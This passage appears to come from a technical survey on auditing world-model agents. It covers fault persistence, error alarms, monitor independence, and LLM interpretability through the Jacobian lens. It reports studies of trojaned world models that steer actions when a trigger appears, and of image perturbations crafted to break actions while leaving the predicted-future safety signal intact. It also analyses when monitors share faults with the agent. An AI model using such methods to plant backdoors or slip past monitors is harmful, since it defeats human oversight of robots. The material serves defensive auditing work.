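Functions that rely on an encoding may be unable to correct an error in it. Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, prove that if an encoder gives the same vector for two situations in which the same action has different results, no transition model can be right about both. They describe the world model as a "centralized point of failure" for planning, training and evaluation. Their proof assumes that one image reveals the whole situation and that the transition model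 receives only the encoding of the current image. A recurrent agent such as Dreamer might use its memory of earlier images to tell the situations apart, so the theorem applies less directly to it.

### What distance in the internal state measures

LeWorldModel's planner chooses actions by the distance between internal states, so how far a false state misleads the model depends on what that distance represents. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distance reflects little of the physical task. On pairs of Push-T images, the rank correlation between internal and physical distance was 0.13 for LeWorldModel and 0.70 for DINO-WM, which uses a pretrained image encoder. On the cube task, it was 0.00 for LeWorldModel and 0.46 for DINO-WM.

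Probes could still read most of the physical state from both models. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by "metric leverage", the average contribution of one direction in the internal state to the squared distance between two random states. It equals twice the variance along that direction. Suppose the direction that encodes the pallet's position has a variance of 0.01, while the other directions' variances add up to 10. A probe can scale up the small values and read the position exactly. But this direction contributes only 0.1% of the squared distance, so the pallet's position would have almost no effect on a planner that relies on distance.

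Bhosikar and colleagues reproduced the correlation of 0.13 but interpret it differently. When they moved only the block, the internal distance rose quickly and then levelled off. A 16-pixel shift produced 59% of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, and a 32-pixel shift produced 88%. Most random pairs are already near this ceiling, so it is hard to tell from their internal distances which pair is further apart. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41. Copying only the block's pose from one scene into another reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between them.

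These findings are compatible. Internal distance responds strongly to the block's position, but it levels off at large displacements and so ranks them poorly, which may hurt planning. Hu and colleagues added a training term that makes internal distance follow physical distance, and average success rose on all five of their tasks with both search methods. Training the model to make the physical state easier to read gave less consistent gains.

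Because of the ceiling, the same error in the state could change the plan when the goal is near but have little effect when the goal is far. The auditor should therefore vary the distance to the goal before concluding that planning doesn't depend on the faulty part.

### How long a fault outlasts its cause

A wrong state can persist after its cause, such as glare or a blocked camera, has gone. To test this, the auditor ends the fault, restores normal observations, and records how many steps perception, memory and planning each take to recover. A false image drops out of a three-frame input after three steps, but a recurrent agent may keep the error for much longer. If each new observation removed 10% of the remaining error, 12% of the original error would be left after 20 observations.

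Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanWorld*, compared recurrent and short-memory agents using a fault deliberately trained into their world models. When a magenta sphere was in view, the altered model made the agent favour one fixed action. The actor or planner itself was unchanged, so the fault had to reach it through the world model. The sphere appeared halfway through each episode and stayed for 16% of its length. The table gives the distance between the agent's actions and the fixed action, so a low value means that the fault controls the agent:

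| Agent and task set | Sphere in view | After removal | Unaltered agent, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, DeepMind Control | 0.030 | 0.138 | 0.961 |
| R2-Dreamer, DeepMind Control | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.945 |
| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 0.217 | 0.866 | 0.880 |
| DreamerV3, RoboDesk | 0.322 | 0.305 | 1.154 |
| R2-Dreamer, RoboDesk | 0.319 | 0.379 | 1.165 |
| TD-MPC2, RoboDesk | 0.094 | 0.981 | 1.029 |

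The fault continued to control the two recurrent agents after the sphere disappeared, but TD-MPC2 returned almost to normal once the sphere had left its short observation window. On one task, keeping the sphere in view for the whole episode raised TD-MPC2's loss of performance from about 18% to 99.8%, so the fault could control this agent too. *TrojanTO* (2025) reports the same limit in another kind of agent, where a planted fault stops acting once its cause leaves a window of fewer than 20 steps.

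This contrast is weaker evidence about ordinary faults than it looks, because Huang and colleagues trained the fault to persist, over eight steps for the recurrent agents but only two for TD-MPC2. When they left this training out for DreamerV3 on Finger Spin, the distance after removal rose from 0.0078 to 0.7992, close to the unaltered agent's 0.927. The response while the sphere was in view hardly changed. On a drawer-opening task, leaving the training out raised the distance from 0.2688 to 0.6092, against 0.8877 for the unaltered agent, so some of the effect persisted without it. A recurrent state can therefore hold a fault for a long time, but recurrence alone doesn't ensure that it will.

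An attempted repair also weakened the lasting effect much more than the immediate one. Huang and colleagues removed 15% of the units, choosing ones that were inactive in normal operation, and retrained the model on clean data. The distance measured after the sphere was removed rose from 0.0076 to 0.5341, but the distance with the sphere in view stayed below 0.03. An auditor who tested only for lasting effects would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

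Zhang and colleagues studied how errors persist without training a fault into the agent. On four control tasks, they disturbed the images in only the first or only the second half of each episode. R2-Dreamer's average score over the five targeted image changes was 0.71 with the first half disturbed and 0.78 with the second. The researchers attribute the difference to errors stored in the recurrent state. Disturbing every second image gave 0.74, but disturbing every fourth gave 0.93, close to the 0.95 for random noise. Frequent clean images apparently let the agent correct itself.

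But the agent's surroundings can also preserve the effects of a fault. A simulated walker that falls early in an episode has to get up again, whatever its memory contains, and it loses reward while it does so. It loses less if it falls near the end, so early disturbances could do more harm even to an agent with no memory.

The auditor can test whether the wrong route comes from the robot's memory or its new position by resetting one at a time in a simulator. In the first run, the robot starts where the fault-free run left it but keeps the faulty memory. In the second, it stays where the fault took it but receives the fault-free run's memory of the pallet. If the wrong route persists only in the first run, the faulty memory is causing it, and if it persists only in the second, the new position is.

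### Sound predictions and wrong actions

World-action models learn to predict future images and robot movements together, so they are a good place to check whether a shared state makes functions fail together. If it always did, a robot's predictions would go wrong whenever its actions did. Some developers hope to use the predicted future as a safety signal. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) tested whether small changes to the input images could make the actions fail while barely changing the predicted future.

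They used three models on 40 simulated manipulation tasks from a benchmark called LIBERO, with 20 trials of each:

| Model | No fault | Fault aimed at actions | Fault aimed at actions while preserving the predicted future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces only actions in operation | 96.5% | 43.1% | not applicable |
| Produces actions and future together | 98.1% | 61.5% | 63.0% |
| Predicts the future, then derives actions from it | 98.4% | 66.1% | 67.0% |

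When Li and colleagues tried to keep the fault from changing the predicted future, it still reduced success almost as much. But the prediction also changed almost as much, with its average distance from the normal prediction falling only from 14.01 to 13.04, or about 7%. Random noise of the same strength also cut success to 71.0% in the model that produces both outputs together, so these models are fragile even without a carefully chosen fault.

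Comparing successful and failed episodes gives better evidence for the separation. Actions had usually shifted further in the failed episodes, while the shifts in the predicted future overlapped in size between the two groups. The size of the error in the predicted future was therefore a poor indicator of whether the robot would fail.

A prediction can be wrong even if the fault leaves it unchanged. If the fault makes the arm move left instead of right, a correct prediction of the arm's future should change too. The auditor should therefore compare the predicted future with both the fault-free prediction and the result of the action actually taken. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) finds that agreement between predicted futures and actions is associated with success, but it also describes failed runs that look consistent because there is so little movement.

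Whether the two outputs should fail together also depends on the model's design. *SteerTrace* (2026) notes that in some world-action models the part that produces actions takes the predicted future as input, while in others future prediction is only a training objective. In the second kind, a correct prediction could not correct a bad action. Li and colleagues' result is therefore a counterexample to the idea that outputs built on shared representations always fail to the same degree, but it doesn't show that the outputs fail independently.

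### Common cause or propagation

None of these studies completes the coupling test, because none measures several functions under one ordinary fault, restores only the affected part of the state and measures again. They differ in what they show about the route of the fault:

| Study | Route of the fault | Evidence for a common cause | Evidence for propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Camera image to state to actor | Moderate but indirect | Strong from image to action, weak for memory |
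| Bhosikar and colleagues | Goal image to encoded goal to plan | Little | Strong |
| Huang and colleagues | Altered world model to unchanged actor or planner | Little | Strong, including over time, but for a trained fault |
| Li and colleagues | Camera image to actions and predicted future | Weak, since the outputs suffer unequally | Unclear, since the models differ in what the actions read |

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the evidence for a common cause comes from image changes aimed at the critic. A Dreamer agent doesn't use its critic to choose actions, so a wrong estimate of future reward can't change what the agent does during the test. Yet image changes chosen to lower that estimate often hurt performance the most. They probably altered parts of the state that both the critic and the actor read, though they may instead have disrupted the state so broadly that anything reading it would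 have failed.

Bhosikar and colleagues' false-goal experiment is almost purely a case of propagation. The false goal and the present scene have separate vectors, so the fault doesn't enter the agent's record of where the block is now. Their experiment with altered camera images comes closer to a shared fault, because the false present state feeds every prediction. But LeWorldModel's planner receives information about the present only through those predictions, so the fault still reaches planning by propagation.

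Zhang and colleagues' framework already records the state, the critic's estimate, the actor's output and the prior and posterior at every step. An auditor could use those records to measure how far each image change moves every quantity, not just the one it was meant to disturb. The auditor could then test for a common cause by taking the part of the state that the critic depends on from a clean run and copying it into the disturbed run. If this restored both the critic's estimate and the actor's output, while copying an unrelated part of the same size restored neither, the two functions would have failed from a common cause.

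## Testing the model's own error signals

In a test area, an auditor can use ceiling cameras to see when the robot's internal state is wrong. The robot has no such check in normal operation, so developers often give agents an alarm based on the world model itself. When the alarm goes off, the robot can stop or plan less far ahead. But if the alarm depends on a faulty state, the fault that makes the plan wrong may also keep the alarm from going off, so the auditor has to test which errors it detects.

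### Three signals

To measure ensemble disagreement, a developer trains several transition models from different random starting weights and computes the spread between their predictions. The models tend to make similar predictions where data are plentiful but extrapolate differently in rarely recorded situations. Disagreement therefore indicates uncertainty that more data could reduce. It doesn't measure randomness in the world, since five good models can all predict a 50% chance that a worker moves the pallet.

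The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prior and posterior measures the agent's surprise at a new observation. Distance from the training data measures how much the current states and actions differ from the recorded ones.

| Signal | Does it need a new observation? | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | No, so the agent can compute it during an imagined rollout | Predictions that the training data were too scarce to settle | An error that all the transition models share |
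| Gap between prior and posterior | Yes | A prediction that doesn't fit what the agent observes next | Anything the observation doesn't show or the encoder doesn't register |
| Distance from the training data | Not for an imagined state | Unfamiliar states and actions | A wrong state that looks familiar |

Suppose the robot's state implies a 10% chance that the pallet blocks aisle 3, when the correct figure is 80%. Behind the rack, the camera shows only shelving. The prior and posterior then agree about the pallet, so this part of the gap is close to zero whether the state is right or wrong. When the robot turns into the aisle and sees the pallet, the posterior probability rises to, say, 99%. For the single question of whether the aisle is blocked, the gap is

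$$
0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.10} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.90} \approx 2.22,
$$

compared with 0.18 if the prior had been 80%. The signal is now clear, but the robot is already in the aisle. Distance from the training data may give no warning at all, because a state that has lost the pallet can look like thousands of training states in which the aisle really was clear.

### Surprise as an alarm

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, built an alarm from the prior–posterior gap of DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. To avoid choosing a threshold by hand, they run the model again with an empty memory $h_0$, once with the current image $x$ and once without it. With $q$ as the normal posterior, the alarm goes off when

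$$
\mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, p(z\mid h)\,] > \mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, p(z\mid h_0)\,] - \mathrm{KL}[\,q \,\|\, p(z\mid h_0,x)\,].
$$

The left side is the usual gap. The right side is the threshold, which measures how much closer the image alone, without memory, brings the model to the posterior. The gap exceeds this threshold if the image no longer helps or the prediction from memory is very poor.

They changed the rules of simulated environments after training and ran 300 episodes with each change. In unchanged environments, the alarm's false-positive rate was at most 1%. The alarm detected invisible cars in an Atari game almost immediately. But when they changed the damping of a simulated four-legged runner, detection took 90 to 113 steps on average, and the size of the gap distinguished changed from unchanged conditions barely better than chance. The warehouse robot might similarly detect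 a missing rack at once but not a floor that has become slippery.

The alarm can also go off in a harmless situation that the agent never explored. One agent had always approached a door from the left, so its world model had not learned what the other side looked like. An ordinary view of that side set off the alarm, even though the environment had not changed. Training with approaches from both sides raised detection accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

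### Five predictors that agree on a wrong answer

Ensemble disagreement can give a warning before the robot enters the aisle, but only if the transition models differ about the relevant fact. Suppose the robot has five of them, all starting from the state that has lost the pallet. They put the chance of a blocked aisle at 9%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 11%. The estimated times through aisle 3 are then 47.2, 48, 48, 48 and 48.8 seconds, while the real average is 104. With $t_i$ for the five estimates, their mean squared error splits into two parts:

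$$
\frac15\sum_i (t_i-104)^2 = \underbrace{(48-104)^2}_{\text{error of the average}} + \underbrace{\frac15\sum_i (t_i-48)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} = 3136 + 0.256 .
$$

Disagreement is only the second part. Its square root, the standard deviation, is half a second, although the average is wrong by 56 seconds.

In another aisle, the state is correct but the robot has little experience. The five models estimate the chance of a blockage at 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so their predicted times range from 88 to 120 seconds. If the true chance is 80%, their average is right, but the standard deviation is 11 seconds. An alarm that triggers when the standard deviation exceeds 5 seconds would stop the robot in this aisle and let it drive into aisle 3. Adding more transition models wouldn't help in aisle 3, because they would all use the same wrong state.

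Developers use ensembles with a common internal state. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), five prediction heads share one recurrent network, and the training program cuts imagined rollouts short when the heads disagree too much. Each head initially trains on its own sample of the data, which makes their predictions more diverse. Disagreement among the heads can expose uncertainty about how to interpret the shared state, but it can't restore information the state has lost.

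### Disagreement in imagined rollouts

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement reveals the errors that build up in a Dreamer-type model. The four simulated control tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making three different bodies run or hop. For each task, they trained the model five times with a continuous $z$ and five times with a discrete one. Five additional predictors supplied the disagreement signal.

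For each trained model, they ran 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states. They took the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starts and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones, then ran ten more rollouts from each. To measure physical error, they decoded the body's predicted position from the internal state and compared it with the position that the same actions produced in the simulator.

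The physical error of the imagined rollouts grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level, even as the physical error kept growing. In posterior-informed rollouts, which real observations correct at every step, the errors stayed small from familiar starts and shrank from unfamiliar ones, so a poor decoder alone is unlikely to explain the growing error in the imagined rollouts.

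Berger and colleagues explain this by the rollouts drifting towards familiar regions of the internal state. For example, a rollout might begin with a runner stumbling and turn into a normal run, while the same actions in the simulator make the runner fall. The predictors were trained on many normal runs, so their predictions agree about what comes next. Familiar states also tend to come from successful behaviour, which is consistent with the finding that imagined rollouts systematically overestimated reward. An actor trained on such rollouts could learn actions that do well only in imagination.

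Disagreement may have fallen partly because of how Berger and colleagues selected the starting states. They chose the unfamiliar starts because disagreement was unusually high there, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The result for familiar starts is stronger evidence, because disagreement stayed low as the error grew, even though unusually low values tend to rise by chance.

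### Models that work on measured states

Many robot models use no camera images and instead predict directly measured quantities such as joint angles and speeds. An error in these predictions can lead to an implausible speed or posture unlike anything in the training data. Transition models often disagree about such states, so their disagreement can rise with the error. But when models predict a learned state, the predicted vector can look normal while representing the wrong situation.

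Berger and colleagues' evidence for this contrast is qualitative. They plot example rollouts on two-dimensional maps of the states, in which a measured-state model becomes unstable and the image-based model returns to familiar paths. They took the image-based examples from the best training run on each task. The measured-state model came from a different method and ran on a different version of the cheetah task, so the type of state wasn't the only difference. They call these results observations rather than definitive findings. Their quantitative comparisons of disagreement, physical error and reward concern the image-based models. Vakalis looked for a similar drift in PreJEPA, which also works on images. The predicted outcomes moved towards the training data, but the full pattern Vakalis had specified in advance did not appear.

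Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured how well disagreement predicts error in a published measured-state model of a four-legged robot. The model's five prediction heads also take their input from one recurrent network. Across 20 stretches of recorded movement, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. If the errors were normally distributed, 68% should have been within one standard deviation, but only 4.6% were. Even after a single step, only 16% were.

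The released software averages the five predictions at every step and feeds the average back to all five heads. Because the heads share the same history, their spread can't build up as the error does. When Singh let each head continue from its own predictions, 33% of errors fell within one standard deviation. The shared history may also explain part of the Biased Dreams result, because Biased Dreams measured disagreement between predictors one step at a time along a single rollout.

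Singh's ranking result supports the view that disagreement is more informative in measured-state models, but it comes from one robot walking with one gait. The model may also have been trained on the recordings.

### Near and far from the training policy

Alongside the matched-intervention audit, Vakalis tested whether PreJEPA's five transition models disagree more when their errors are larger. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 under random actions, which is indistinguishable from no relation. When Vakalis varied the starting situations and the actions separately, disagreement ranked the errors less accurately as either moved away from the training data. The warehouse robot faces this problem when it considers a route it rarely takes, which is when it most needs a warning.

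A natural remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as riskier even when the models agree. Vakalis combined disagreement and distance from the training data with equal weights. In PreJEPA this improved the rank correlation by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting it, to two other model families:

| Model family | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
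| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combined score ranked errors slightly worse in both, and in each of the three LeWorldModel runs. Distance was a much weaker signal, so giving it half the weight probably diluted the better one. These tests included unfamiliar starts and actions, so disagreement doesn't always fail outside the training policy's behavior. The differences are small and come from one task, and another way of using distance might work. But a correction that helps in one model family needs to be tested again before anyone uses it in another.

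### Validating an alarm

The auditor first decides which errors the alarm should catch. For the warehouse robot, these could be predictions of the pallet's distance that are off by more than a metre after ten steps. The true distance has to come from the ceiling cameras. If the auditor used the robot's own posterior as the truth, a prediction of a clear aisle would count as correct when the encoder had missed the pallet.

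The auditor sets the alarm's threshold on one group of runs and tests it on others, keeping ordinary routes and random actions separate. These invented results show why:

| | Ordinary routes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Serious errors | 50 | 300 |
| Serious errors without an alarm | 10 (20%) | 240 (80%) |
| Alarms on acceptable predictions | 95 of 950 (10%) | 140 of 700 (20%) |

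On random actions, the alarm goes off for 20% of the serious errors and 20% of the acceptable predictions, so it doesn't distinguish them. Pooling these results with those from ordinary routes would hide this, because the alarm would go off for 29% of all serious errors and 14% of all acceptable predictions. Even on ordinary routes, only 40 of the 135 alarms catch serious errors. The developer has to decide whether catching those 40 errors is worth 95 unnecessary stops.

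The test also has to cover the planner's full horizon. If the robot's planner predicts 40 steps along each route, a good result after one step or ten isn't enough. In Singh's model, the spread had to be multiplied by 6.6 to match the errors after one step and by 31 over 100 steps, so a threshold chosen for one step would allow errors nearly five times as large over the longer horizon. When Singh used a separate multiplier for each horizon, about 68% of errors fell within one standard deviation, as they should, but over 100 steps only 84% fell within two, where 95% would be correct. Very large errors were therefore still more common than the corrected spread implied.

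An alarm should also indicate error better than a step count does. Prediction errors usually grow with every imagined step, so the number of steps already gives some indication of the error. In Singh's test, disagreement did better than the step count from eight steps onwards. The auditor should include the plans that the planner selects, because a planner searches for high predicted reward and may find plans whose reward the model overestimates.

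The controlled fault from the coupling test shows whether the alarm fails when the planner does. The auditor blanks the pallet out of the recorded images and compares the number of alarms with and without the fault. If unsafe routes become much more common but alarms don't, the fault has disabled both.

Estimating any of these rates reliably requires enough independent cases. If an alarm catches all 30 independent serious errors in a test, it could still miss up to about 10% of such errors, at 95% confidence.

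Better performance doesn't prove that an error signal detects errors. *ELVIS* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains several critics that all read one Dreamer-type state, and uses their disagreement to decide how much distant imagined rewards should count. Replacing this mechanism with one that ignores uncertainty considerably lowered the average score on 14 simulated tasks. But the signal adds disagreement to the predicted value, so it can be high simply because the predicted value is high. The scores show that the signal helps control, but they don't measure how often it identifies a wrong prediction.

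### What makes an outside monitor independent

A monitor can catch a fault only if the fault doesn't affect it in the same way. Wang and colleagues apply this to world models that serve as evaluators, whose results are worth less when the evaluator isn't sufficiently independent of the agent. What the monitor needs of its own depends on the fault:

| What the monitor has of its own | Fault it could catch | Fault that could still affect both | Main cost |
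|---|---|---|---|
| Transition models | A transition that the agent has learned poorly | A wrong shared state | Training and running more networks |
| An encoder and memory | A pallet that has dropped out of the agent's state | A blocked view or dirty lens | A second perception system |
| Training data | An object missing from the agent's recordings | A fault in a common sensor | New recordings and labels |
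| A sensor, such as a camera above aisle 3 | A pallet hidden from the robot | Gaps in common training data | Equipment and maintenance in every aisle |
| A rule, such as entering only if a sensor has confirmed in the past minute that the aisle is clear | A plan based on a false belief that the aisle is clear | A wrong reading from that sensor | Slower routes, and someone has to foresee the hazard |

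Separate networks alone may bring only a modest gain. Singh trained complete models independently instead of using heads on a common network, which took 3.5 times as many parameters. This reduced the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 1.8 in tests on 20 unseen stretches of movement, but the spread remained too small. All the models still received the same measurements and learned from the same recordings.

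A separate monitor can also be slow to run and raise many false alarms. Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their surprise alarm with RIQN, an ensemble that predicts the observations directly and doesn't use the agent's internal state. RIQN detected changed damping in a pole-balancing task within 2 to 5 steps, while the surprise alarm took 20 to 25. But RIQN's false-positive rate on that task reached 68%, and an alarm that goes off that often will usually go off soon after a change by chance. RIQN was also roughly 500 to 1,300 times slower to run.

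Separately built systems can fail on the same difficult cases, so the auditor shouldn't estimate joint misses by multiplying two miss rates. It's better to count the errors that the monitor catches and the agent's alarm misses. In the invented test with random actions, the agent's alarm missed 240 of 300 serious errors. Suppose two monitors each catch 80 of the 300. One uses a ceiling camera and catches 70 of the 240, which leaves 170 undetected. The other reads the agent's state and catches only 24 of the 240, which leaves 216, because most of the errors it catches had already set off the agent's alarm.

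## Auditing agents built on language models

Suppose a language model takes over route planning in the warehouse. A program around the model, called a harness, sends it text descriptions of the camera images, lets it use tools such as "drive to aisle 3" or "list the blocked aisles", and returns the results as text. The auditor can keep the same audit query, but no vector $h$ passes from step to step, and there may be no separate transition model to run from a chosen state.

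Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and process them through a fixed series of layers. Each token has its own vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Attention lets later tokens retrieve information from earlier ones. The recurrent robot had to carry information about the pallet through twenty updates of $h$, but a transformer can retrieve it directly from the tokens that mentioned the pallet. This makes the auditor's job harder, because any of many tokens and layers may hold a copy.

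### Internal state, context and stored notes

Information about the pallet can be in three places:

| Place | What it consists of | How long it lasts | Which functions can share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state | Vectors for every token at every layer | As long as the tokens stay in the context | Processes within one call to the model |
| Context | The text the model receives, including instructions, camera descriptions, tool results and its own earlier output | Until the harness shortens or summarises it | Every call that includes the text |
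| Stored notes | A file or database outside the model | Until something overwrites it | Every call, and every other agent, that loads the notes |

A call is one run of the model on one context. Some harnesses use separate calls to interpret observations, update the notes and choose actions. If these calls exchange only text, the agent's perception, memory and planning can share the context and the notes but not the internal state. A note that wrongly puts the pallet in aisle 5 then passes the error to every call that has the note in its context. If one call represents the pallet wrongly but this doesn't affect what it writes or does, the error ends with that call.

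Text is easier to test than a learned vector because the auditor can read and edit it. If the model relies on its notes, changing "aisle 3" to "aisle 5" in them should change the route. But the original camera description may still be in the context, where the model can use it instead of the notes, so the auditor has to change both. Patching has the same problem, since a patch at one token leaves copies of the information at other tokens.

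The language model can predict the result of an action in its internal computation, in written reasoning, or by calling a simulator as a tool. A simulator gives the agent a separate transition model, but the agent may not use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine vision-language models a simulator to consult before acting. In the four interactive tasks, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Even so, most of the models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average when they had access to it. Some agents called it in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused about 15% of the predictions. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. An auditor should still record how often the agent consults its simulator and whether its choices follow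 the results.

### The Jacobian lens

The internal state is harder to examine. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), looked for a part of it that many processes read. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, which published the research. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that a small "global workspace" makes selected information available to many specialised processes in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that pops into a person's head, which they can describe, with the brain activity that adjusts their posture, which they can't.

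The researchers started from information that the model could put into words. They took the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ and calculated how a tiny change to it would alter the final layer's vectors, both at that token and at later ones. They then averaged the result over many tokens and 1,000 texts:

$$
J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\ t'\ge t,\ \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].
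$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ is an average Jacobian, which describes how small changes in one vector affect another. Multiplying $J_\ell h_{\ell,t}$ by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates concepts the model could talk about from those that happen to affect the next word in a single context.

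This "Jacobian lens" gives one direction in the internal state for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of all sums of a small number of these directions, usually at most 25, with non-negative weights. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't require labelled data, and the auditor doesn't have to choose a particular quantity to look for. But the basic lens can only identify concepts whose name is a single token.

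The J-space has three structural features that Gurnee and colleagues associate with a workspace:

- **It occupies the middle layers.** On a scale where the last layer is 100, meaningful content appears at about layer 38. After about layer 92, the lens mostly shows the next word.
- **Its capacity is limited.** About 25 directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the internal state. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any one time, counting all the middle layers together.
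- **Other parts of the network are set up to pass its contents on.** In the middle layers, the next processing block amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. A small set of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, also copied them. Switching off the 1% of heads that did this most cut the rate at which the model reported an artificially inserted concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not lower it.

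### Which processes read the workspace

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by swapping one concept for another in the J-space and leaving the text unchanged. In one test, the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a hidden step like this, the swap produced the intended answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

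Another experiment tested whether different processes read the same entry. The researchers made the same swap, such as replacing France with China, for questions about a country's capital, language and continent. If each process reads the swapped entry, all the answers should change to those for China, and for this pair they did. Across 16 kinds of question, including some about months, animals and numbers, swaps gave the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures occurred where the lens had shown the original concept only weakly.

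The researchers also checked whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the internal state. They built a vector for each hidden concept by averaging activations, without using the lens, and split it in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 trials. Swapping the rest did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-space fixed. A probe could therefore succeed by reading information that the model's reasoning barely uses.

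The experiment closest to the coupling test used passages in Spanish. The researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space and compared the effects on several tasks:

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "French" instead of "Spanish" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Franc instead of peseta |
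| Continue the passage | Still in Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Still notices an inserted French sentence |

Over eight passages, the answers to the first three kinds of question changed in nearly every trial, while the last two tasks were largely unaffected. One false entry therefore caused several errors that agreed with one another, as expected from the argument for coupled failure. But the model still had the correct information elsewhere, and the last two tasks used it. Checking how the model continues the passage could have exposed the error, while asking it further questions about the language might have seemed to confirm it.

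Replication has been partial. Anthropic invited responses to the research, which appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One contributor, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, repeated some of the experiments with colleagues on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Nanda considers the core claims replicated and the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling. The multilingual results held up, but the poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, possibly because of experimenter error or a weaker model. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the hidden concept. A simpler explanation is therefore possible for Qwen, because the vectors for concepts such as France and Paris may be so closely related that changing one partly changes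 the other. In Claude, swapping the hidden concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation.

### Whether the workspace is a shared world model

The J-space is good evidence of a shared state, since verbal reports and several kinds of inference depend on the same entries. The J-space also affects choices. In one test, the model had to repeat or switch its previous choice depending on whether the outcome had made it "happy" or "sad". Swapping the represented strategy reversed the choice in both directions.

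A world model also has to represent how things are related, and the lens doesn't show this. If the lens finds "pallet", "blocked", "three" and "five" while the language model is choosing a route, the auditor still can't tell which aisle is blocked. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens treats the workspace as a flat collection of concepts, although the model may organise them in ways the lens can't show.

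The experiments also don't test for a transition model, which would predict how an action changes a situation. Replacing a spider with an ant shows only that the model uses a fact about the represented animal. To test for a transition model, the auditor would have to move the represented pallet from aisle 3 to aisle 5 and check whether the predicted results of both routes change correctly. The J-space is therefore better described as a shared workspace, which may hold part of a world model.

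Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models reproduce the brain's workspace, which relies on recurrent connections, and they take no position on whether the models have subjective experience. They regard the lens as an incomplete approximation and don't know what causes information to enter the J-space. They also don't claim that monitoring the J-space would reveal every harmful plan, because a well-practised behaviour might not pass through it.

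### Testing whether different histories lead to one state

An auditor without access to an agent's internal state can still test whether the agent behaves as if it had a coherent one. Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed two such tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on taxi routes through New York, written as sequences of turns towards a destination. At any point on a route, the true state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

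The compression test compares two routes that bring the taxi to the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The taxi has the same options in both cases, so the model should accept the same continuations. The distinction test compares routes that lead to different intersections. Here the model should identify the continuations that are possible from one intersection but not from the other.

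Checking only the next turn can make a model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a taxi can turn left at either of two corners, but after one of those turns a one-way street keeps it from turning right. Only the two-turn sequence "left, then right" distinguishes the corners. A model trained on random routes scored 100% on compression when Vafa and colleagues considered only single turns, but 50% when they also considered longer continuations. A model trained on shortest routes had more trouble recognising that two routes led to the same place when more two-way streets met there.

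An incoherent map matters when something forces the taxi off its expected route. The researchers replaced some of the models' chosen turns with other legal ones and found that the models often couldn't complete a valid route afterwards. They ran a similar test on Othello and found that, by their measures, a model trained on synthetic games had recovered the true state of the game, while one trained on championship games had not. A model can therefore do well on familiar sequences without having a state that supports unfamiliar ones.

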